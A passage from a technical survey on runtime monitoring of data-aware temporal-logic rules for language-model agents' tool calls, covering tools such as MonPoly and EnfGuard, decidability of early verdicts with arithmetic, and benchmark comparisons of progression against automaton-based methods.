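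A shared value also lets several machines divide up a large log. In a case study with Google, Basin and colleagues cut logs with more than 26 billion events into slices and ran MonPoly on each slice separately. An invoice log could be cut by invoice number. For the directory rule, a file and its confirmed directory have different paths, so every machine would need a copy of all the confirmations.

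### What the monitor may forget

An agent that runs for months produces a long trace, and in the worst case MonPoly's memory use grows polynomially with the length of the trace. How much a monitor can delete from memory depends on the relation between the arguments.

If the calls share an invoice number, the monitor needs to keep only the latest amount due for each invoice. Otherwise, it has to keep every total and every discount, because a future payment could match any combination of them, including an old total with a discount the agent hasn't fetched yet.

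If a rule only tests whether arguments are equal, the monitor can delete a value once no later call can contain it. For example, it can delete a basket's identifier after a shopping server closes the basket, provided the server never reuses identifiers. A value can matter long after its last appearance when the rule uses a computed relation. Ana may confirm "/home/ana/reports" only once, but the monitor needs that path to check every file the agent writes there.

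Some computed relations make earlier entries redundant, so the monitor can delete them. If approved limits never expire, the monitor needs to keep only the highest one. For directories, a later confirmation of "/home/ana" makes an earlier confirmation of "/home/ana/reports" redundant, because every file in the smaller directory is also in the larger one. A later withdrawal of "/home/ana" also makes all earlier entries below it redundant. To find these entries, the monitor has to check whether one path contains another.

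Time limits also reduce what the monitor has to store. If approvals last 30 days, the monitor can delete older ones, and for each invoice it needs only the most recent, because that one expires last. Basin and colleagues use this method in their survey's worked example. Expiring spending limits can require the monitor to keep more than one approval. If a manager approved 5,000.00 yesterday and 2,000.00 today, the monitor has to keep both, because the higher limit expires first.

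### Combining an automaton with a solver

*Monitoring Modulo Theories* (Decker, Leucker and Thoma, 2014) removes the restriction on direction by adding an SMT solver. A rule can then use values without first getting them from an event, but its data conditions must belong to a theory for which satisfiability is decidable.

Suppose payment numbers must increase by one:

G(pay_no(x) → X pay_no(x + 1))

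The method starts by treating pay_no(x) and pay_no(x + 1) as true-or-false statements. An existing algorithm then turns the remaining temporal formula into an automaton, a machine whose state changes as it reads the trace. In principle, the monitor runs one copy of this automaton for each of the infinitely many values of x. Most copies behave identically, so the monitor groups them in what Decker and colleagues call a constraint tree. Each branch has a condition on x, and each leaf stores the state shared by all copies whose x meets the conditions leading to it.

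1. At the start, one leaf represents every x.
2. The agent makes payment number 17. The solver finds that pay_no(x) is true for x = 17 and false for other values, so the monitor splits the leaf. The copy for 17 now waits for payment 18. (The monitor also splits off x = 16, for which pay_no(x + 1) is true, but that copy's state doesn't change.)
3. The agent makes payment number 19. The solver finds that x = 17 and x + 1 = 19 can't both hold, so the copy for 17 reports a violation.

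The number of solver calls for each event grows linearly with the size of the tree. It can also grow exponentially with the number of data conditions in the rule, since the monitor may have to consider every combination of true and false values for those conditions.

Even with the solver, some verdicts come late because the automaton treats the data conditions as independent of one another. For example, it can miss a contradiction between x > 5 now and x < 0 later. Finding all such contradictions is harder, and Felli and colleagues proved it undecidable in general for rules that compare values at different steps.

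Decker and colleagues tested their method on small Java programs with up to 10,000 steps, using the solver Z3 on an Intel i5 750 processor. The time per step stayed constant. Checking their slowest arithmetic rule, which limits how far an object may move between two measurements, took 4.2 milliseconds per step. For rules that only compare identifiers, a simple solver written for that purpose was about 100 times faster than Z3.

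These times are short compared with the seconds a language model often takes to choose its next call. But the largest constraint tree tested had a size of only six, and Decker and colleagues expect the time to grow at most linearly with the number of objects the monitor tracks. If a tree of size six takes 4.2 milliseconds, one of size 6,000 would take about four seconds under linear growth.

Hublet and colleagues measured EnfGuard and MonPoly in 2025 on an AMD Ryzen 5 5600X. They replayed each log at the fastest speed they tried that the tool could keep up with.

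| Tool | Rules | Average time (ms) | Longest time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonPoly | six fraud rules with sums and other aggregates | 0.16 to 0.48 | 1 |
| EnfGuard | the same six rules | 5.1 to 54 | 9.4 to 392 |
| EnfGuard | six privacy rules with Python functions | 0.30 to 0.93 | 2 to 4 |

Moving part of the privacy rules into Python barely changed EnfGuard's times. On the fraud rules, EnfGuard was about 20 to 110 times slower than MonPoly, but it can also block events or trigger new ones, while MonPoly only reports violations. EnfGuard could handle all 39 rules in the whole test as written, while MonPoly could handle 31, some only after manual rewriting. On eight rules for a large distributed computing platform, neither tool was consistently faster, and each failed to keep up with the log on a different rule.

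## Which arithmetic rules allow verdicts about every continuation

The monitors in the previous section mostly calculate with values that are already in the trace, but an early verdict also depends on calls that the agent hasn't made yet. The trace can continue in infinitely many ways, and for some arithmetic rules no algorithm can account for all of them.

### Four monitoring states

At any point, the trace so far either satisfies a rule or violates it, and some continuation may or may not be able to change that. This gives four monitoring states:

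| State | Trace so far | Can a continuation change this? |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent satisfaction | satisfies the rule | no |
| Current satisfaction | satisfies the rule | yes |
| Current violation | violates the rule | yes |
| Permanent violation | violates the rule | no |

The rule of Winkler and colleagues that x always increases and at some point equals 2 is G(x' > x) ∧ F(x = 2), where x' is the next value of x. It can be in three of these states:

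| Values of x | State | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | current violation | x can still rise to 2 |
| 0, 1, 2 | current satisfaction | a lower value next would break the rule |
| 0, 3 | permanent violation | x would have to fall to reach 2 |

The rule is never permanently satisfied, because the next value could always be lower. The shorter rule F(x = 2) is permanently satisfied as soon as x is 2.

The instalment rule from the first section has the same form, with the total paid so far as x and 1,054.00 in place of 2. After instalments of 600.00 and 500.00, a monitor that evaluates only the trace so far reports a violation, but it also reported one after the first instalment, when nothing was wrong, so the operator would learn about the overpayment only at the end of the run. With an early verdict, the operator learns about it at the second instalment and can stop the agent before it pays any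 more.

*Monitoring Data-aware Temporal Properties (Extended Version)* (Gianola, Montali and Winkler, 2026) describes an agent that looks for the cheapest concert ticket. Offers arrive one at a time, and the agent must bookmark a new ticket if it is cheaper than the one already bookmarked, and otherwise keep the old one. Suppose a rule also requires the agent to end up with a particular ticket that costs 100 euros. Once the agent has bookmarked a ticket for 95 euros, it can't go back to the more expensive one, so the violation is permanent. Without early verdicts, the operator wouldn't find out until the last offer.

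"Every continuation" includes continuations that would never happen in practice. If an auction's timer only counts down between bids, the monitor can't use that fact unless the formula includes it. Felli and colleagues show how to write the steps of a whole auction as such a formula.

### Lookahead

Felli and colleagues' logic for linear arithmetic and Geatti and colleagues' logic for any theory both have lookahead, so a condition can compare x with its next value, x'. Looking further ahead adds nothing essential, because a rule can refer to the value of x two steps ahead as u', where u is an extra variable that always holds the next value of x.

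At the last step of a trace, x' has no value. Felli and colleagues treat every comparison that contains x' as true there. Otherwise no trace could satisfy G(x' > x), because every finite trace has a last step. But this also means that every trace satisfies F(x' > x), even if x never increases. To require an increase, a rule has to use F(X true ∧ x' > x), where "X true" means that there is a next step. Geatti and colleagues avoid the problem with two symbols for the next value, one that makes comparisons true at the last step and one that makes them false.

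If a rule has no lookahead, a monitor can always determine its state, however much linear arithmetic the rule contains. Suppose that every payment equals the total minus the discount, no discount is negative, and at some point a payment exceeds the total:

G(a = t − d ∧ d ≥ 0) ∧ F(a > t)

Each of the three conditions is true or false at each step, which makes eight combinations. An SMT solver finds two of them impossible. One of the impossible combinations has all three conditions true, so no trace can satisfy the rule. In the other, a = t − d, the discount is negative, and the payment is no greater than the total.

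The monitor then no longer needs the numbers. It can treat the six remaining combinations as six letters and use the methods for plain temporal logic, which is decidable. This works because the values at one step don't restrict the values at the next, so any possible combination can follow any other.

Lookahead removes that independence. After the values 0, 1 and after the values 0, 3, x has increased and isn't 2, so the same conditions are true in the rule about reaching 2. But only the first trace can still satisfy the rule. Demri and Quaas (2023), in *Constraint Automata on Infinite Data Trees*, point out a related difficulty. On an infinite trace, a rule that x always increases forces x to take infinitely many values, even though the formula names none of them.

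### A rule that describes a computer program

With lookahead and addition, a rule can describe the run of a computer program step by step. The simplest programs for this purpose are those of a two-counter machine, which has a numbered list of instructions and two counters, x and y, that hold non-negative whole numbers. An instruction can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it or test whether it is 0. Marvin Minsky showed in the 1960s that such machines can carry out any computation, so no algorithm can decide for every machine whether it will eventually halt.

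This small machine moves the contents of x into y:

1. If x is 0, go to instruction 3. Otherwise subtract 1 from x and go to instruction 2.
2. Add 1 to y and go to instruction 1.
3. Halt.

To describe it in temporal logic, let s be the number of the current instruction. Each possible step becomes a formula:

| Step | Formula |
|---|---|
| x is 0, go to 3 | s = 1 ∧ x = 0 ∧ s' = 3 ∧ x' = x ∧ y' = y |
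| subtract 1 from x, go to 2 | s = 1 ∧ x > 0 ∧ s' = 2 ∧ x' = x − 1 ∧ y' = y |
| add 1 to y, go to 1 | s = 2 ∧ s' = 1 ∧ x' = x ∧ y' = y + 1 |

If the machine starts with x = 2 and y = 0, the trace is:

| Position | s | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

Call the three formulas A, B and C. The whole rule is:

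s = 1 ∧ x = 2 ∧ y = 0 ∧ G(s = 3 ∨ A ∨ B ∨ C) ∧ F(s = 3)

The first part sets the starting values. The part with G requires each step to follow an instruction until the machine halts, and the part with F requires it to halt. A trace can therefore satisfy the rule if and only if the machine halts, as this machine does.

The same translation works for every two-counter machine. An algorithm that could decide whether some trace satisfies a given rule could therefore decide whether any given machine halts, which no algorithm can do. Felli and colleagues use this argument to prove that satisfiability is undecidable for rules that look only one step ahead.

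Nobody would write this rule for an agent, but the rule "the balance falls by the amount of each payment" (b' = b − a) also calculates each value from the one before.

### From satisfiability to monitoring

Monitoring is at least as hard as satisfiability. For any rule ψ, a trace with a single call violates X ψ because there is no next step. If some trace satisfies ψ, the agent can continue with that trace, so the state of X ψ is current violation. Otherwise, it is permanent violation. A monitor that always found the right state would therefore decide satisfiability, which is undecidable for rules with linear arithmetic and lookahead, so no such monitor can exist for all of these rules.

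A monitor can still find some of the answers by using the solver to check whether one more call could satisfy the rule, then two, and so on. If the theory itself is decidable, this search eventually finds a suitable continuation whenever one exists, which is why Geatti and colleagues call the satisfiability problem semi-decidable. If no continuation exists, the search may never end, so the monitor may never report a permanent violation, the verdict that calls for the operator to act.

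Whoever writes the rule has to restrict it to guarantee an answer. The main restrictions work by limiting what the monitor must store. The monitor can summarise the past as a formula about the current values, and if only finitely many summaries are possible, they eventually repeat and the search can stop.

### Comparisons without addition

One such class allows lookahead but no addition. Its conditions compare two variables, or a variable and a constant, using =, ≠, < or ≤. The research literature calls them monotonicity constraints. The rule about reaching 2 belongs to this class, and so does a rule for an agent that negotiates a price:

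G(o' > o ∧ p' = p) ∧ F(o = p)

One rule requires each offer o to be higher than the last, the asking price p to stay the same, and the offer to equal the asking price at some point. As soon as an offer exceeds the asking price, no continuation can satisfy the rule.

The monitor summarises the past by eliminating old values from its formulas. Over the rationals, "there is a u with x < u and u < y" is equivalent to the comparison x < y. Eliminating values from such comparisons never introduces a new constant, so a fixed list of variables and constants allows only finitely many different comparisons. With x' = x + 1, by contrast, each step needs a new summary, because x is 1 more than its starting value, then 2 more, then 3 more, without end.

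Integers are harder to handle than rationals because comparing them also implies minimum gaps. If x < u < y, then y is at least x + 2, and another value in between makes it at least x + 3. Felli and colleagues handle this by starting from the actual values at the end of the trace and treating all gaps beyond a certain size as equal. They proved that monitoring is always possible for comparisons over both the integers and the rationals.

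The choice between integers and rationals can change the verdict. Suppose each offer must be higher than the last, the last offer was 1, and the agent must make one more offer and then offer 2. Over the rationals it could offer 1.5 first, but no integer lies between 1 and 2, so over the integers the violation is permanent. A monitor for amounts in cents should therefore use integers.

Comparisons are enough for some real systems. Felli and colleagues cite a specification for a magnetometer on a NASA drone in which every numerical condition compares sensor values. Demri and Quaas report that satisfiability for integer comparisons on infinite traces is PSPACE-complete, the same complexity as for plain temporal logic.

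Gianola and colleagues extend the class with database look-ups, such as the price of a ticket in the earlier example. A continuation may add new tickets to the database, but it can't change the price of a ticket that the agent has already seen. Monitoring stays decidable if no look-up takes a number as its input and the look-ups don't form a loop. A rule can look up an invoice's supplier and then that supplier's payment limit, but it can't look up an employee's manager, because the manager is also an employee and the chain of look-ups could go on for ever.

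### Remainders

Another class covers rules about calendars and other repeating patterns. Its conditions, called integer periodicity constraints, can test whether two variables are equal, compare a variable with a constant, and compare remainders.

For example, let each step be a payment and let n be the number of the day, where day 1 is a Monday. The following rule requires all payments to fall on the same weekday and at least one to fall on a Wednesday:

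G(n' ≡ n mod 7) ∧ F(n ≡ 3 mod 7)

If the first payment is on day 5, a Friday, every later payment must also be on a Friday, so the violation is permanent after one payment.

Monitoring is always possible for this class because the monitor needs only the remainders, the equalities between variables and the position of each variable relative to the constants in the rule. But rules in this class can't compare the size of two variables, so they can't include the condition n' > n or require later payments to have later dates.

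### Short chains of values

A rule can also combine lookahead with any linear arithmetic if it doesn't link values in long chains. In a diagram of these links, each variable has a dot at each step, and a line joins any two dots that appear in the same condition. If two variables must be equal, their dots merge into one. The rule has bounded lookback if there is a limit, however long the trace becomes, on the length of paths that don't visit the same dot twice.

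Suppose the agent reads an invoice's total and discount at each step and pays the difference at the next:

G(a' = t − d)

Each payment is linked to one total and one discount, which are not linked to any other payment, so the longest path has two lines. In G(x' > x), each value of x is linked to the next, so the path grows with every step. The path also grows under the balance rule b' = b − a, because each balance is linked to the next.

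If chains are short, the monitor can summarise the past with a limited number of old values. Felli and colleagues proved that this makes monitoring possible. Rule writers can test whether a rule stays within a particular limit, such as five lines, but no algorithm can decide for every rule whether some limit exists.

### Minimum gaps

Suppose an agent must wait at least 60 seconds between payments. If z and z' are the times of consecutive payments in seconds, the condition is z' − z ≥ 60. Conditions of the form x − y ≥ k, where k is a non-negative integer, are called gap-order constraints. An algorithm can decide whether some trace satisfies a rule made of these conditions, but monitoring such rules is undecidable.

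The difficulty comes from negation. To distinguish permanent satisfaction from current satisfaction, the monitor has to decide whether a continuation could break the rule. It therefore needs to know whether the negated rule is satisfiable. Negating two gap-order constraints can give:

¬(x' − x ≥ 2) ∧ ¬(x − x' ≥ 0)

For whole numbers x and x', if x' is greater than x and less than x + 2, it must be x + 1, which is how a counter machine adds 1. Similar pairs of constraints can subtract 1 or keep a counter unchanged, so negated gap-order constraints can describe a two-counter machine.

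Comparisons without addition don't have this problem, because the negation of x < y is y ≤ x, which is another comparison.

For gap-order rules, an operator can still find out whether a violation is permanent, because this depends only on whether the original rule, with the values so far filled in, is satisfiable, and that is decidable. However, the monitor can't always determine whether a rule that holds now could still be broken.

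### Arithmetic in conditions that don't repeat

*Decidable Fragments of LTLf Modulo Theories (Extended Version)* (Geatti, Gianola and colleagues, 2023) proves that satisfiability is decidable for several wider classes of rules. For rules without lookahead and rules with bounded lookback, the result holds for any decidable theory, not only arithmetic.

It also holds for rules whose only temporal operators are F and X. One example is a rule that at some point two instalments in a row add up to the balance b:

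F(X true ∧ a + a' = b)

Each condition in such a rule needs to hold only once, so the solver has a limited number of conditions to combine. But such a rule can't use G to say that something is always true.

The remaining classes restrict only the conditions that may have to hold at step after step. These are the conditions inside G and those on the left of U, which Geatti and colleagues call iteration conditions. If they are all comparisons without addition over the rationals, or all periodicity constraints over the integers, the rest of the rule can use any linear arithmetic. For example, an agent may have to raise its offer o until the offer and the shipping cost s add up to at least 500:

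(o' > o) U (o + s ≥ 500)

The repeated condition is a comparison, and the addition needs to hold only at the end.

These results don't automatically extend to monitoring, again because of negation. The negation of an F formula is a G formula, so an addition that needed to hold once may now have to fail at every step. Winkler and colleagues avoided this problem for two kinds of rule, safety and co-safety. Every violation of a safety rule is permanent, as is every satisfaction of a co-safety rule, so the monitor never has to check whether a continuation could reverse them. The offer rule is a co-safety rule, since nothing the agent does after reaching 500 can change the verdict. Its repeated condition is a comparison, so a monitor can always determine the rule's state if the amounts are rational numbers.

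This also settles what happens to the auction rules about price increases of 20%, which in whole cents have the form 5p' ≥ 6p. "At some point the price rises by at least 20%" is a co-safety rule, and "every price rise is at least 20%" is a safety rule. Monitoring is decidable for both. But suppose a rule requires every rise to be at least 20% and the price to equal 1,000 at some point:

G(5p' ≥ 6p) ∧ F(p = 1000)

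This rule is neither a safety nor a co-safety rule, and it belongs to none of the classes above. A monitor can still reach a verdict easily in particular cases. If the price is 900, for example, the next price must be at least 1,080, so the violation is permanent. But there is no guarantee that a monitor will always find the answer.

| Conditions in the rule | Satisfiability | All four states |
|---|---|---|
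| Linear arithmetic without lookahead | decidable | decidable |
| Comparisons without addition | decidable | decidable |
| Periodicity constraints | decidable | decidable |
| Linear arithmetic with bounded lookback | decidable | decidable |
| Linear arithmetic, with only F and X | decidable | decidable for co-safety rules |
| Linear arithmetic, but only comparisons or only periodicity constraints as iteration conditions | decidable | decidable for co-safety rules |
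| Gap-order constraints | decidable | undecidable |
| Any linear arithmetic with lookahead | undecidable | undecidable |

### Where the invoice rule belongs

The full invoice rule says "for every invoice" and then looks back through the trace. The logic of Geatti and colleagues doesn't allow temporal operators inside quantifiers, so it is easiest to begin with a single invoice. Let t and d be the latest total and discount at each step, and let a be the amount if the agent makes a payment. The rule becomes:

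G(pay → a = t − d)

This rule has no lookahead, so a monitor can always find its state. It is also a safety rule, so a wrong payment violates it permanently, and an ordinary monitor detects the violation just as early.

Early verdicts become useful when the company adds something that the agent must achieve. Suppose that the invoice is final and that the agent must make a payment of at least 1,100.00:

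G(pay → a = t − d) ∧ G(t' = t ∧ d' = d) ∧ F(pay ∧ a ≥ 1100)

If the total is 1,240.00 and the discount is 186.00, the rule permits only a payment of 1,054.00. The violation is already permanent before the agent pays anything. Without the middle part of the rule, a continuation could change the total, so the state would be current violation.

The middle part adds lookahead, but only in equalities between two variables, which merge all the totals into one dot and all the discounts into another. The longest path goes from a payment to the total, then to a second payment, the discount and a third payment. This path has four lines, so the rule has bounded lookback.

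Revisions are harmless if each one replaces the total and the discount together, because the chain then starts afresh. Separate updates are riskier because they link a new total to the old discount, the next discount to that total, and so on without end. Such links can even be used to count. For example, if the correct payment was 5.00 before the total changed and 6.00 afterwards, and the discount stayed the same, the total must have risen by 1.00. Rules that allow these unbounded chains no longer have bounded lookback.

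For instalments, calculating the balance inside the rule with b' = b − a also creates an endless chain. A program outside the formula can instead record the total paid so far, p. The rule is then G(p' > p) ∧ F(p = 1054), which uses only comparisons.

The simpler rule leaves out the size of each instalment. If the company also limits each payment to 400.00 and allows only one more, an agent that has paid 600.00 can't reach 1,054.00. The simpler rule still permits a single payment of 454.00, so the monitor reports only a current violation. Leaving out a condition only adds possible continuations, so it can delay a verdict of permanent violation but can't produce a false one.

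When there are many invoices, the monitor can run a separate copy of the rule for each invoice number. This doesn't work if the invoices share a budget, because a payment on one reduces what the agent can pay on the others.

### Numbers of fixed width

The undecidability proof relies on counters that can grow without limit. If every variable has a fixed number of bits, the variables can take only finitely many values, and the problem becomes decidable even with addition and lookahead.

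*SafeTap* (Rodríguez and Sánchez) applies this approach to a simulated four-legged robot. A language model translates commands such as "move slowly" into 17 bits, which describe the robot's foot contacts, gait, speed, turning and posture. Another 20 bits describe conditions such as the terrain, slope and battery level. A program called a shield checks each action and replaces any that would break a rule.

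One of Rodríguez and Sánchez's rules limits the robot's speed to 3 on slippery ground. A condition on the surroundings limits the change in slope to 2 per step. With unlimited integers, this condition would need addition and lookahead at every step and would link the slopes in an endless chain. With 5 bits, however, the slope has only 32 possible values, so it is always possible to determine whether a suitable shield exists. Answering this question is harder than monitoring because the shield has to cope with every possible change in the surroundings.

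The robot's 37 bits allow about 137 billion combinations at each step. Solvers don't usually try them one by one, but in the worst case their running time is exponential in the number of bits. A two-counter machine with 32-bit counters has 2⁶⁴ pairs of counter values, or about 18 quintillion, so a decidable problem may still take too long to solve in practice.

Fixed-width arithmetic can also change the verdict. With 4 bits, 15 + 1 is 0. Take the rule that x increases by exactly 1 at each step and at some point equals 2:

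G(x' = x + 1) ∧ F(x = 2)

If x starts at 3, the violation is permanent for ordinary integers. With 4 bits, x rises to 15, wraps round to 0 and reaches 2 after 15 steps, so the monitor reports a current violation instead of a permanent one. Adding the condition x' > x prevents the wraparound and restores the correct verdict. The slope condition must also account for wraparound, because with 5 bits 0 − 31 is 1, and simple subtraction would treat a drop from 31 to 0 as a change of 1.

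Even without addition, the bit width limits what a trace can contain. A 4-bit payment number that always increases allows at most 16 payments. If an agent has used number 15 and still has an invoice to pay, the monitor reports a permanent violation, although the agent has done nothing wrong. The rule's author must choose a width that covers the whole run and leaves room for intermediate results, but each extra bit doubles the number of possible values.

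## Computing early verdicts and what they cost

A monitor can prepare for every possible trace before the agent starts, or it can work out after each call what the rule still requires. Both approaches give correct early verdicts for the rule that x always increases and eventually equals 2. They differ in how much work they can reuse and which rules make them run forever.

### An automaton with four states

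Felli and colleagues turn the rule G(x' > x) ∧ F(x = 2) into an automaton. The condition x' > x refers to the next value of x, which is not yet available to the monitor. They therefore first restate the condition in terms of the past, so that from the second step on, x must be greater than its previous value. The automaton then reads only whether x has increased and whether x is 2 at each step.

| State | What has happened so far | Where the next value leads |
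|---|---|---|
| A | nothing | B if x is 2, otherwise C |
| B | x has always increased and has been 2 | B if x increases, otherwise D |
| C | x has always increased but has not been 2 | B if x increases to 2, C if it increases to another value, otherwise D |
| D | x has failed to increase | D |

The trace satisfies the rule exactly when the automaton is in state B. If the rule contained no numbers, the monitor could also get the early verdict from the diagram, just by checking which states the automaton can still reach. State C would mean a current violation because it leads to B, while D would mean a permanent violation because nothing leads out of it.

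With numbers, state C can be misleading because it doesn't record how large x is. The values 0 and 3 lead to C, but to move from there to B, the next value would have to be both greater than 3 and equal to 2, which is impossible. In an example by Felli and colleagues, x takes the values 0, 1, 3 and 4. The automaton is in state C after each of them, although the violation becomes permanent at 3.

### Adding a constraint graph

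A constraint graph supplies the missing information. Each node pairs an automaton state with a formula about the values x can have there. The graph for state C starts with the formula x = x₀, where x₀ is the value of x when the monitor computes the verdict.

To follow an arrow of the automaton, the method renames the old value of x to u, adds the conditions on the arrow, and eliminates u. Felli and colleagues show this for a slightly looser rule, in which x may also stay the same. The arrow from C to B then requires x ≥ u and x = 2, which gives the formula

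∃u (u = x₀ ∧ x ≥ u ∧ x = 2)

Since u equals x₀, quantifier elimination reduces this to x₀ ≤ 2 ∧ x = 2. Other routes to B stay in C for a while first, or continue to higher values after reaching 2, but they don't allow any further starting values. The method joins the formulas of all the B nodes with "or" and eliminates x as well. Only x₀ ≤ 2 is left, so in state C the monitor just has to check whether the current value satisfies x ≤ 2:

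| x | State | x ≤ 2? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | yes | current violation |
| 1 | C | yes | current violation |
| 3 | C | no | permanent violation |
| 4 | C | no | permanent violation |

For the original rule, in which x must increase, the same calculation gives x < 2. The verdicts are identical because x is never 2 in state C.

When a trace satisfies the rule, the monitor needs the opposite condition, which is true when a continuation can still break the rule. The method builds this condition from the nodes outside B. In state B it is always true, since the next value can always be lower.

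Building the automaton and the graphs takes nearly all the work. After that, the monitor only updates the state and makes one comparison per call, without a solver.

### Why the graph can grow without end

The graph is finite only if its formulas eventually repeat. Suppose x stays in state C for several steps under the original rule. The formulas below omit the condition that x is not 2, which makes no difference here. After one step, the formula is x > x₀. After two steps, it is ∃u (u > x₀ ∧ x > u). Over the rationals, this is equivalent to x > x₀, so the method can reuse the earlier node.

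Over the integers, each increase widens the minimum gap, from x ≥ x₀ + 2 to x ≥ x₀ + 3 and so on, so every step adds a new node and the construction never ends. The monitor needs only the condition x < 2, which the construction finds at the first step. The later nodes don't change that condition, but the basic method still adds them because it merges only equivalent formulas.

For integer comparisons, Felli and colleagues make the graph finite by starting from the actual value of x and treating all very large gaps as equal. But the monitor then needs a new graph for each new value in the trace, so it can no longer prepare everything in advance.

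Gianola and colleagues build their graph backwards. They start from state B and work out what x must have been one step earlier. If y is the next value, the arrow from C to B gives ∃y (y > x ∧ y = 2), which is equivalent to x < 2. This formula is about the current value, so the method doesn't need x₀. The method also works for some other theories, including arithmetic combined with database lookups. But the construction may not end. Over the integers, further steps back give x < 1, then x < 0, and so on.

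The automaton can also be too large to build, even for a rule without arithmetic. In the worst case, building it takes time doubly exponential in the length of the rule.

### Rewriting the rule after each call

Winkler and colleagues use a method called progression, which needs no preparation. After each call, the monitor rewrites the rule into a formula that the rest of the trace has to satisfy. For the rule about reaching 2, the rewriting works like this:

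1. G(x' > x) stays in the formula, because it also applies to the rest of the trace. The monitor adds a copy of x' > x for the current step.
2. In that copy, the monitor replaces x with its current value and renames x' to x, because the next value will be the current one a step later.
3. F(x = 2) stays in the formula unless x is 2 now, in which case the monitor removes it.

After x = 0, the remaining rule is

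(x > 0) ∧ G(x' > x) ∧ F(x = 2)

The monitor asks a solver for temporal formulas whether any trace satisfies this. A trace with the single value 2 does, so the violation is only current. Suppose that the next value is 3 instead. The condition x > 0 is then true and drops out, and the remaining rule is

(x > 3) ∧ G(x' > x) ∧ F(x = 2)

No trace satisfies this formula, because x would have to start above 3 and increase to 2. The violation is permanent.

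The monitor also checks whether the trace so far satisfies the rule. It rewrites the rule a second time, as if the current call were the last. F(x = 2) then becomes true or false depending on the current value, and any comparison containing x' becomes true. The result is false after x = 0 and true after the values 0, 1 and 2. When it is true, the monitor must also check whether later calls could violate the rule. Here the remaining rule is (x > 2) ∧ G(x' > x), which a next value of 1 would violate, so the verdict is "currently satisfied".

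| Does the trace satisfy the rule now? | Question for the solver | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | Can a continuation satisfy the remaining rule? | current violation | permanent violation |
| yes | Can a continuation violate the remaining rule? | current satisfaction | permanent satisfaction |

For a safety rule such as the invoice rule G(pay → a = t − d), the monitor can skip the question in the top row, because every violation is permanent. If the operator doesn't need to distinguish current from permanent satisfaction, the monitor can check such a rule without a solver. For a co-safety rule, the monitor can skip the question in the bottom row. The rule about reaching 2 is neither kind, so the monitor can't skip either question.

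Skipping a question can also keep the monitor from getting stuck. To show that a continuation can break the safety rule G(5p' ≥ 6p) about price rises, the solver needs to find only one rise that is too small. The skipped question is about a condition that must hold at every step, and a solver could run forever trying to answer it.

*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) applies progression to language-model agents without a solver. Its basic algorithm reports a violation only when the remaining rule has simplified to "false". The paper's rules contain no arithmetic, but this test can miss violations of rules that do. For the rule about reaching 2, the remaining rule after 0 and 3 is impossible to satisfy but doesn't simplify to "false". If x keeps increasing, the rule never simplifies to "false", so the monitor would never report the permanent violation.

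### How long the remaining rule can become

Each rewriting step can double the length of the formula. For example, φ U ψ means ψ holds now, or φ holds now and φ U ψ holds from the next step on. The rewritten formula therefore contains the original and rewritten copies of both parts. After n calls it can be about 2ⁿ times as long as the rule, or about a thousand times as long after ten calls and a million after twenty. A solver check can then need memory exponential in the number of calls.

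Usually most of the formula simplifies away. The remaining rule for "x increases and reaches 2" never has more than three parts, because each new value settles the comparison left over from the previous step. Winkler and colleagues found in their experiments that formulas rarely grew as much as the worst case allows.

The monitor can also save the solver's answers and reuse them. A rule without arithmetic has only finitely many remaining rules after suitable simplification, so on a long trace they eventually repeat. Saved answers help less with arithmetic, because the remaining rule contains values from the trace. The answer for a formula with x > 3 can't be reused directly for the same formula with x > 4. But once a verdict is permanent, the monitor can stop checking the rule.

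### The comparison on arithmetic rules

In September 2026, Winkler and colleagues compared progression with `ada`, an older tool based on work by Felli and colleagues. Because `ada` is written in Python and uses a simple method to build automata, they also reimplemented its approach in C++ with a faster automaton library. They tested 36 formula-trace pairs and gave each tool 180 seconds to process the whole trace.

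| Source of the formulas | Pairs | Solved by progression | Solved by rebuilt automaton method | Solved by `ada` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples for `ada` | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Examples for the solver BLACK | 14 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Examples for the monitoring tool Lola | 12 | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 36 | 32 | 19 | 10 |

Progression solved every pair that either of the other tools solved. On the pairs that both methods solved, it took on average 28% of the rebuilt method's time and 12% of `ada`'s.

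The benchmark is small and repetitive. It contains about ten formulas or families of formulas, each tested with both integers and real numbers. Some appear in several sizes, and three appear twice for each type of number. Progression solved 13 more pairs than the rebuilt method, but eight of these involve formulas about emissions, four come from one family of BLACK examples, and the last is a rule about an increasing value. The four pairs progression failed to solve are the largest examples from two families, so larger examples are a problem for it too.

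Several of the rules are about measurements such as blood sugar, heart rate and temperature, and none concerns an agent's tool calls. The results are good evidence that progression can work where building a constraint graph fails, but the 28% figure may not hold for invoices.

Run time depended heavily on whether the numbers were integers or reals. For the rule about an increasing value, the rebuilt method took 0.075 seconds with real numbers but timed out with integers, as one would expect if its graph kept growing. `ada` solved both versions in about six seconds each. For one of the emissions rules, progression was slower with real numbers, taking 28 seconds compared with about 0.09 seconds with integers. Anyone who tests a monitor for payments in cents should therefore use integers.

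### The comparison on rules without arithmetic

Winkler and colleagues had far more pairs for rules without arithmetic. They based 4,471 on formulas from a competition for program-synthesis tools and 3,637 on records of business processes. Progression solved 18% more pairs than the automaton method, but the automaton method was about twice as fast on the pairs both solved.

Large rules account for much of the difference. Each business-process rule joins many small requirements with "and", and the automaton for all of them together can become too large to build. The automaton method solved 2,621 of these pairs (72%), and progression solved 3,535 (97%). On the competition formulas, the automaton method was often faster for small rules but had no advantage for rules with more than about 80 different basic statements.

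Progression may be slowest when the agent has broken a rule beyond repair, a weakness that matters to an operator. Whenever it timed out on a pair that the automaton method solved, the final verdict was permanent. To reach a permanent verdict, the solver has to prove that no continuation of a certain kind exists, which is usually harder than finding one.

Winkler and colleagues also ran both methods in parallel. The monitor starts with progression while another thread builds the automaton, then switches to the automaton once it is ready. The combined monitor solved about 30% more pairs than the automaton method alone and was about 20% faster on average than progression alone. The automaton was ready in time to take over in 60% of the competition problems and 51% of the business-process problems. However, the combined monitor failed on 40 competition problems that progression solved by itself,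 or about 1% of the total that progression solved.

### Choosing a method

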